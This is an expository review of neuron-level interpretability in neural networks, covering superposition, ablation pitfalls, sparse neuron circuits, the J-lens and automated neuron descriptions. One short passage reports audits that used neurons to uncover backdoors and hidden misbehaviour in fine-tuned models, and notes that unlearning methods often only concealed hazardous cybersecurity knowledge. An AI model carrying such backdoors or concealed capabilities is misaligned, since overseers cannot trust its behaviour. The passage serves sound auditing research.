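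The links can also be of different kinds, since "iy" is linked to "diy" by spelling and "diy" to "do it yourself" by meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier studies of how polysemanticity arises did not check whether the inputs that excite a neuron share a word form. This objection hardly applies to the toy networks of Lecomte and colleagues, which contain no words, but in a language model an observer could easily mistake a neuron that tracks spelling for one that responds to an arbitrary mixture.

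Knowing how a neuron developed during training makes it easier to describe but does not make its activation more specific. If the same activation can come from "diy" or "do it yourself", an observer must look at other neurons to tell which phrase is present, but might not need them to tell whether the text is about doing things oneself.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", along with weak tools for studying them. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

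This counts against the idea that the original layer was hard to read simply because it had too few neurons for its features. But modern image networks such as ConvNeXt have a residual stream that carries information past each layer. If the improvements included one, some of the overlapping features could have moved there. An easily interpretable neuron can also have several related meanings, so we can't infer from the percentage how many neurons an observer could read alone.

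Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If he is right that this holds in the late layers, it is hard to reconcile with the usual account of superposition, because specific objects are rare enough for unrelated ones to share neurons with little interference.

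In a more extreme experiment described by 雷峰网, he cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the ten neurons. All ten remained interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

The experiment shows that a severe shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixing. But it is a weaker test of superposition than the 48-fold reduction suggests. Curves and circles are common in photographs, and the toy models predict that a network will ignore common features that don't fit rather than pack them together. These models also treat features as independent, whereas curves at neighbouring angles are closely related and a single neuron can usefully cover several of them. Features are rarer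 and more varied in late layers, so shrinking a late layer in the same way would be more informative.

### Two famous cases from 2020

Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. According to 雷峰网, he now believes that it detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars, flames and the spray from fireboats, while round shapes drive it in the negative direction. (InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the negative values exist only before the nonlinearity and later layers never receive them.)

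The original argument for polysemanticity addressed the possibility that a single shared feature explains the neuron's responses. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, if cats and cars excited the neuron because both were sleek, snakes and ferrets should excite it too, but researchers found only cats and cars. Flames and spray would pass the same test if the shared feature were a V shape. Olah and colleagues had also taken the whiskers, eyes and fur in the optimised images as evidence that the neuron responded to cats themselves. Cammarata answers that the optimisation added these details because the network had seen so many animals in training. He adjusted the method to keep the images closer to how real photographs activate the network.

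Researchers could test whether the neuron detects V shapes by comparing its activations on V shapes without any animal or car with its activations on cats and cars without the V. Even if it does detect V shapes, an observer still couldn't tell from a high activation alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.

The other case is a circuit in which a car detector appeared to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons in the next layer. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors interpreted this as superposition: the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing downstream uses this combination. He adds that this is the only such circuit he has ever seen, and that he knows of no other published example.

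According to 雷峰网, gradient tracing and ablation led him to conclude that the supposed dog neurons instead detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. On this reading, images optimised to activate them showed dogs because the training data contained far more dogs than cars. The neurons feed separate circuits that classify cars and dogs.

If no later neuron recovers "car" from the combination, the original explanation of this circuit loses its main support. An outside decoder might still recover "car" from the same neurons, but that would not explain why training connected them this way. Under the new interpretation, the network itself also has to read neurons together in a sense, because "facing the camera" is equally true of a car and a dog, and later circuits must combine it with other evidence to tell them apart.

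### Predictions and replies

The explanations can all be true of different neurons, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Meanings of one neuron | Effect of more neurons | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | often unrelated, especially things that rarely occur together | existing features get more room, but new ones can take it up | combinations of neurons |
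| Incidental polysemanticity | unrelated, paired by chance | fewer shared neurons if the number of features stays the same | in the toy network, the sign of one neuron |
| Features at an angle | related or unrelated | no definite prediction | combinations of neurons |
| Recursive generalisation | related through a chain of steps | narrower, more specific neurons | the neuron's broad meaning, with other evidence when needed |

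A network's width is therefore a poor test unless researchers also know how many features the network represents. In the study by inneratom-ai, larger language models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This could be because each neuron in a larger model responds to fewer things, but it could also be because larger models represent more features that still share neurons.

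Downstream use is a better test, but its value depends on what is measured. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result fits recursive generalisation well, but it also fits superposition, which works because unrelated features that share a neuron seldom occur together. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the neuron contributes to unrelated concepts on different occasions, and whether later neurons combine it with others to recover those concepts. Cammarata notes that a neuron's apparent second function can disappear when researchers look at what comes next. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until researchers saw that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

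Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts that it extends to the neurons. The stream needs compression more because every layer shares it. Compressing features in the neurons too would add too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the compression freed. Linsefors also points to a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. This is some evidence for Linsefors's view, but a method that overlooks rare components would give the same result.

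Critics of Cammarata's essay have mostly questioned how far its conclusions reach. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Even if Hilton's figure is correct, it doesn't help explain why a neuron's meanings end up together, since a network could be built from related meanings and still be far too large for anyone to have understood much of it.

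## What a neuron does to the output, and what happens when it is changed

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if two unrelated inputs activate the neuron equally, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases. The model can still respond to the two inputs quite differently. This makes a neuron's effects hard to infer from the neuron alone and complicates experiments that change one neuron at a time.

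### One vector, two effects

Let x_A and x_B be the stream on inputs A and B just before a neuron acts, and suppose its activation is a on both. Afterwards the stream holds

x_A + a·w_out on input A, and

x_B + a·w_out on input B.

The difference between the two is still x_A − x_B, so the neuron has not helped separate the inputs. Later layers can still use whatever information attention and the other neurons added about them.

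This example uses invented numbers for the Llama neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(j + r − 3), where j is how far the stream points towards "John" and r is how far it points towards religion. The John neuron raises j from 0 to 2 on both prompts. If r is 2 on the Gospel prompt and 0 on the password prompt, the later neuron's activation is 1 on the Gospel prompt and 0 on the password prompt. Removing the John neuron would lower the later neuron's activation to 0 on the Gospel prompt and leave it at 0 on the password prompt.

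For a small change, we can write the effect of any neuron on a measure m of the model's output as

effect on m ≈ a·(w_out·g)

where g, the gradient, gives the change in m for a small nudge to the stream in each direction. A common choice for m is a logit, the score that the model gives to one possible next token. The activation a and the output vector w_out can be the same on two inputs while g differs, because g depends on every later neuron and attention head that the nudge passes through. Tigges and colleagues rely partly on such differences to separate a neuron's roles.

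No neurons come after the last layer, so nothing can filter out an unwanted contribution from a last-layer neuron, though other neurons can outweigh it. Apart from a final rescaling, a last-layer neuron with a given activation always changes the same logits by the same amounts.

How much one neuron matters also depends on what the others have added, because later layers receive only the total, not the separate vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all add to the same stream of 4,096 numbers. Many of their output vectors must therefore overlap, and different sets of neurons can add up to the same total.

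### Reading an output vector in words

Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Anthropic researchers introduced this tool in July 2026 to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explain. The method nudges the stream at one layer and measures how the stream changes at the end of the model. The results form a matrix, the Jacobian, and averaging it over many positions in many texts gives one matrix J per layer. For an output vector w_out, the lens gives token t the score

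s_t = u_t·(J·w_out)

where u_t is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token t. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the output vector typically promotes.

The John neuron is in layer 28, near the end of the model. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a multiple of −w_out, the opposite of what someone would expect from reading w_out directly. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The description was meant to cover what activates the neuron, and those texts vary more than the neuron's effect on the output.

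In this case, the model doesn't have to tell the two inputs apart to choose the next word, since "John" is right for both. The difference matters for the word after that, and attention can then retrieve information from the prompt about whether it was about passwords or the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap's claim is therefore about outputs. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The John neuron doesn't count against this, because it contributes one concept on two unrelated inputs. If the finding holds widely, few neurons with mixed causes will push the model towards something irrelevant every time they fire. But the finding doesn't help an observer identify what caused a given activation.

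The figure is also a share of the cases sampled, so the share of neurons that ever contribute two unrelated concepts could be higher. Even a rate of 1% can matter when many neurons act together, because two or three neurons in a set of 250 would each be contributing two unrelated concepts.

The lens also has limits. Because J is an average over texts, the lens gives an output vector the same reading in every context, apart from its sign and size. In the invented example, nudging the stream towards "John" raises the later neuron by 1 per unit on the Gospel prompt and by 0 on the password prompt. If one text in fifty were religious enough to produce the increase of 1, and the rest produced none, the average would be 0.02 and the lens would barely show the effect. The lens could also miss contributions that later layers use without turning them into words, such as a signal that directs attention.

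J-lens readings can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the gradients at some positions in the text are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the J-lens useful but limited and recommends it for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. An incoherent reading might therefore be due to the lens rather than the neuron, and even a coherent reading needs experimental confirmation.

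Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. If the meaning stays roughly fixed, an observer can combine contributions from several layers without translating between them.

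### Zeroing one neuron of a pair

Researchers often test what a neuron does by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero. In the 45° code from earlier, where h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, ablation has side effects that we can calculate exactly. The decoder recovers f₁ as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ as (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

Suppose only the first feature is present (f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0). Both activations are then 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table shows what the decoder recovers after various changes.

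| Change | h₁ | h₂ | Decoded f₁ | Decoded f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| set h₁ to zero | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| set h₂ to zero | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| set h₁ to its average | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| subtract 0.71 from both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting h₁ to zero halves the present feature and gives the absent feature a value of −0.5. A ReLU after the decoder would hide the second error by turning −0.5 into zero. It wouldn't help if h₂ were set to zero instead, because the absent feature would then have a positive value equal to the present feature's.

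In general, zeroing h₁ lowers both decoded values by (f₁ + f₂)/2. The experimenter sees changes in behaviour related to both features and may conclude that the network can't separate them, although the ablation created the interference and the original code has none.

Researchers often replace an activation with its average over a dataset instead of zero, since zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. The table assumes that each feature has strength 1 in a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, and is otherwise absent. Using the average then makes the side effects slightly smaller, but it also affects inputs with neither feature, for which the decoder now outputs a strength of 0.1 for each.

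Removing the first feature cleanly requires changing both neurons in proportion to its direction, as in the last row. This also works when both features are present. With f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the activations are 2.83 and 1.41. Subtracting 3/√2, or 2.12, from each leaves 0.71 and −0.71, which the decoder converts to f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. The experimenter must know the feature's direction and its strength on this input, and can't get both from either neuron alone.

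### Why a single ablation can show too little

An ablation can also have no visible effect even though the neuron contributes to the behaviour. Suppose two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂ drive an output

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

and both activations are 1. Ablating either neuron leaves y at 1, so each appears to do nothing, but ablating both brings y down to 0. The opposite happens if both neurons are necessary, as in y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). Ablating either one then removes the whole output, and the two single effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both. So the effects of single ablations needn't add up to the effect of ablating the group.

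Later neurons can also make up for part of the loss. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons that remove some of what they detect. Suppose one neuron adds 4 units of some direction, other neurons add 6, and a later neuron removes half of the total. The model ends up with 5 units, or 3 if the first neuron is ablated. The ablation therefore shows an effect of 2, although the neuron added 4.

The effect an experimenter finds also depends on what they measure. Suppose that the right answer's logit leads the nearest wrong answer's by 4.5, and that ten neurons each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing any four of them leaves the model correct, and removing five makes it wrong. Removing any one lowers the lead by 1, which an experimenter would find by measuring the logits but miss by checking only whether the answer is correct.

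Factual recall in language models seems to involve this sort of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several paths that a person could interpret. Researchers had treated such results as a reason to give up on neurons as a way to understand models, since no single neuron seemed to hold the fact.

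A fact can therefore be spread over many readable neurons even if no single neuron is enough to identify it. The John neuron, for example, presumably helps with many facts about people and things called John. Knowing the fact beforehand also makes it easier to see how a neuron relates to it. A harder test would be to give someone only the readings of the active neurons and ask which fact the model was recalling.

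### Finding the neurons that matter for a behaviour

If studying neurons one at a time explains too little, we can look for the set that produces a behaviour. Testing every possible set is impossible, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first estimated each neuron's contribution and then tested the highest-ranked neurons together. They call such a set, along with the connections between its neurons, a circuit.

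Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that require a singular or plural verb. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". Some sentences contained a distracting noun, such as "cars" in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They measured m, the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

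They tested each circuit C in two ways. Faithfulness asks whether the circuit is enough when every neuron outside it is set to its average:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M is the full model and ∅ means that every neuron is set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit with all the neurons outside it, so it measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

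Completeness shows whether a circuit leaves out a backup. In the example y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), with zero as the replacement value, a circuit containing only the first neuron would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible score, because the second neuron alone can produce the whole output.

About 200 neurons, out of 459,000 at each token, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and Arora and colleagues conclude that around 100 are enough to control the behaviour. Attention kept working normally in these tests, so the neurons didn't produce the right verb by themselves. The circuits were less sparse in their connections than in their neurons. In a separate test that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, about 100,000 connections were needed to exceed 80% faithfulness.

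### Why earlier comparisons favoured learned features

Many researchers trace circuits through sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, partly because they expected neuron circuits to be much larger. Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured the latents.

In some of those comparisons, the "neurons" were the individual numbers in the vector that the MLP adds to the stream after summing its hidden units' output vectors, rather than the hidden units themselves. No nonlinearity acts on these numbers separately, so there is little reason for a feature to line up with any one of them. Switching to the hidden units' activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

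The other reason was the method of estimating each neuron's contribution. The simplest estimate multiplies the neuron's activation, or the change in its activation between two inputs, by the gradient of m. This estimate can be wrong when the gradient changes as the neuron's activation changes. On the earlier Gospel prompt, the estimated drop in the later neuron's activation from removing the John neuron is 2, but the actual drop is 1.

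Integrated gradients, a widely used alternative, moves the activation from one value to the other in small steps and averages the gradient. In the Gospel example, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. But with enough steps, the estimate for one neuron equals the effect of changing that neuron alone. It therefore misses the same effects as a single ablation and gives both neurons in y = min(1, a₁ + a₂) a score of zero.

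Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the current input. For the Swish function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), RelP keeps the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) fixed and treats the result as proportional to z. A similar rule for min(1, a₁ + a₂) would treat the output as half of a₁ + a₂ and give each neuron a score of 0.5. In a gated neuron, where two terms are multiplied, RelP gives each term half of the credit to avoid counting the product twice.

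The neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder latents. RelP closed the gap and needed only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The autoencoders all came from one published set, with eight latents for every dimension of the vectors they were trained on, so better autoencoders might again give smaller circuits. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

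The results support reading a limited set of neurons together, because a few hundred account for nearly all of what the MLP layers contribute to the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Neither result shows that these neurons are monosemantic. The tests measure only their effect on this choice, and each neuron could have quite different effects on other text.

### From Dallas to Austin

The verb experiment averaged each neuron's contribution over many sentences. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 50 questions about state capitals, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering this question takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They included a neuron in a circuit if its contribution was at least 0.5% of the total of the five highest logits.

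The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The groups are often more specific than their members. Neither of the two neurons in the Dallas group has a description that singles out Dallas, since one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un", and a neuron in the capital group responds to Washington, D.C. Someone who read any of these descriptions alone could easily misjudge the neuron's part in this answer, which is much clearer when the prompt and the other active neurons are considered too.

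The researchers then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Changing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if that group carries the intermediate step. Changing any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. This is good causal evidence, though the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, which made a striking effect easier to find. The 23 neurons are also less than a tenth of the circuit and not a random sample of it, so they don't show how readable the other 234 are.

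A single neuron can also have a large effect. The most important neuron in the "say a capital" group responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So neurons aren't always redundant, and ablating a single neuron can be informative when the effect is large. But the test covered only questions about capitals, and the neuron might do something else on other text.

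Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them. The problem may get worse in larger models, which inneratom-ai found need more neurons per token.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Researchers can use a neuron's activation to detect a particular kind of text, and its output vector to steer the model, which means pushing the model's output in a chosen direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested both uses on open-weight models. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context sets its activation.

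Either an agent based on the language model Claude or a simple similarity search selected suitable neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated description and the J-lens reading of its output vector. Neither method needed labelled examples or further training.

The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

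Polysemanticity is one possible explanation for this difference. An experimenter who steers with a neuron's output vector adds it directly, so it doesn't matter if the neuron has several causes. Adding the John neuron's vector during a recipe should push the model towards "John" just as it does on the Gospel prompt. A detector relies on the neuron's activation, so every other cause of that activation is a potential false alarm. A trained classifier can reduce these errors by giving weights to many units, some of them negative. It also has the advantage of training labels that mark exactly what the experimenter counts as harmful, whereas a neuron's selectivity may not follow the same boundary.

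Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to audit models that further training had changed, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Their test cases included models with backdoors, which behave differently when a trigger appears in the input, and models in which narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also suggested that further training reuses functions that neurons already had. If so, descriptions of the original model's neurons should remain useful.

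They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models scored lower on questions about the subject, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, in which the model changes its answer when it recognises the subject, while the facts remain in its weights.

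## How neurons are described in words, and where the descriptions fail

Several experiments in the previous section relied on short written descriptions of what makes a neuron fire. Language models write most of these descriptions, because even a small network has too many neurons for people to describe by hand. A description can fit a neuron's strongest activations but leave out other things that make it fire. Even if it lists them all, a reader can't tell from the description which one was present when the neuron fired.

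### From top examples to a score

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The initial idea came from Cammarata, who later wrote the 2026 essay on readable neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, explain the steps:

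1. Run the model on 50,000 texts and collect the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show these texts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means the description is useless for prediction.

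Bills and colleagues also had a causal score, which puts the simulator's predictions into the model in place of the neuron's real activations:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones, and D(average) measures the change when they are all replaced with the neuron's average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

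*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored only 0.151 on average. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. A description may score low because the neuron responds to many things, or to one thing that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed an obvious pattern, since its descriptions were worse than those written by people.

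One experiment suggests that descriptions fail partly because of the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions (weighted sums of its neurons' activations) that were easy to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting its weights to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. So some combinations of neurons are much easier to describe than a typical neuron. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the search optimised their scores and there was no similar search for the best neurons.

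### What a high score can hide

A neuron's second meaning can disappear at the first step, when the top texts are selected. Suppose features A and B produce the same range of activations, and A is ten times as common as B. On average, about two of the top 20 texts contain B, but there is a 15% chance that none does. If A is 100 times as common, the chance is 82%. If B's activations are all slightly weaker than A's, 20 texts with A are enough to exclude B from the list.

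If both features make the list, the explainer has to fit them into one short description. It can name both or use a phrase vague enough to cover them, and Bills and colleagues noticed that the descriptions were often too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 30% of them contain the words "related to". One example is "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on Paris. The simulator has to interpret such phrases, and a person might interpret them differently.

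The correlation is also forgiving. Suppose that the neuron fires on few tokens, always with the same strength, and that the simulator predicts either this strength or zero. The score is then approximately

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

where precision is the share of predicted firings that really happen, and recall is the share of real firings that the simulator predicts. A description that covers only half of the firings, but makes no false predictions, scores about 0.71. One that leaves out a tenth of them scores 0.95.

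Both shares refer only to the test texts, which in the original procedure were five of the neuron's strongest and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show how little such a test can reveal. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as "years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does, and the description then gets a perfect score.

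One reason to test on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is that most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no firings at all. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and that Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if polysemanticity were solved. This makes sense for testing an explainer, but the resulting score partly excludes the effects of polysemanticity.

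A description can score perfectly on every possible text and still leave a neuron's activation ambiguous, because the score only measures how well the description predicts activations from text. For example, "cats or cars" could perfectly predict when the cat-and-car neuron activates, but the activation alone wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

A description can accurately state what a neuron fires on without explaining what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate description in both cases.

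### The same unit in four collections of text

A description can also depend on which texts the researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. The paper calls the vector's 768 components neurons, though they are not MLP neurons. For each component they studied, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values in each of four text collections, which together held about 625,000 sentences.

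Component 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three collections. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with the date of a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for components and 14% of the random samples, but they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in the same space. Across the four collections, a component had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

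Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

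Unusual sentences also made the lists less informative. The most atypical 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 components. But removing these sentences did not get rid of the illusion.

Some patterns held across collections. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a component's value rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of component-word pairs showed such a trend, while only 1.9% showed it in all four. That is far more than chance would produce (about 1 in 13 million if the collections were independent), so the components do carry some meaning that is consistent across collections. But fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one collection held in all four.

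These results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons. No nonlinearity acts separately on the components of BERT's vector, so it is unsurprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. Component 221 may in fact respond to all three kinds of sentence. In most comparisons between two collections, every top sentence from one had a higher value than every top sentence from the other, so an apparent second meaning may describe how the component behaves at more moderate values.

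In either case, a user who learned the component's meaning from Quora text would misread its activation in a novel. A new collection of texts can also change which cause of the activation is most likely, as in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the ones that looked most reliable. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, then measured how often the neuron failed to fire when it should. They also searched a large corpus for other text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 check whether it fitted the description, to measure how often the neuron fired for some other reason.

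The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions (precision), but only 50% of the text on which they fired fitted the descriptions (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Within this group, neurons with higher scores from the original procedure did not have better results (the correlation was −0.1).

The 50% figure is more relevant to someone interpreting an activation. It suggests that even a neuron with one of the best descriptions often fires for a reason the description omits. But the figure depends on the mix of test sentences, which doesn't match how common each cause is in ordinary text. The test also counted any activation above zero as firing, while the descriptions came from strong activations, so a user who ignored weak ones might do better.

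Some errors come from poor wording. The neuron described as "days of the week" also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and it did not fire for days that did not follow "on". It may respond to something closer to "on" plus a certain kind of noun. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly for major ones, so "the size of a change" would have been a better description.

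Rewording would not fix most of the descriptions, however. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 neurons that fired on text outside their descriptions and found at least six cases involving opposites, such as a neuron described as responding to "below" that also fired on "above". In most cases, the extra text formed a coherent concept with no apparent relation to the description. One would expect this from polysemantic neurons, although someone who accepts Cammarata's account might look for a chain of related meanings between the description and the extra concept.

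The researchers also tried reading several neurons together. They picked neurons with similar descriptions and trained a linear probe to detect the described concept from their activations. The table gives the F1 scores for these neurons and for neurons picked at random.

| Neurons in the probe | Similar descriptions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
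| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Detection improves as the probe gains neurons, so the additional neurons carry information that the first one lacks. But choosing neurons by their descriptions helps less as the number grows. With 16 neurons, a probe on randomly chosen ones does almost as well, which suggests that information about these concepts is spread widely through the layer.

The last test was causal. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model continues with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran this test for numbers, verbs, places and other common concepts. They swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores.

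On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where the effect was still small. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The descriptions were therefore little help in finding influential neurons, even though such neurons existed and could be found from their activations.

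The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This result may be specific to their tasks or to GPT-2 XL, since Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that could switch many answers about state capitals. Redundancy could also explain the result.

### Descriptions as good as an expert's

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved each step and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected examples from a million chatbot conversations and about 10 billion tokens of web text. For each neuron, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and they kept the highest-scoring one.

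Choosing among candidate descriptions matters because their scores can differ widely. One neuron in the last layer responds to fragments such as the "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". A description that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while another that mentioned "technical information" scored 0.01.

The whole project cost about $21,000. One expert in the comparison below needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that rate the work would have taken an expert more than 27,000 hours.

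Choi and colleagues described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's strongest negative activations come from texts about the Pacific Northwest, while its strongest positive ones mostly involve the east, including a mention of the East Coast. A user who knows the sign of this neuron's activation therefore knows which of two meanings is more likely, although each sign still gets only one description.

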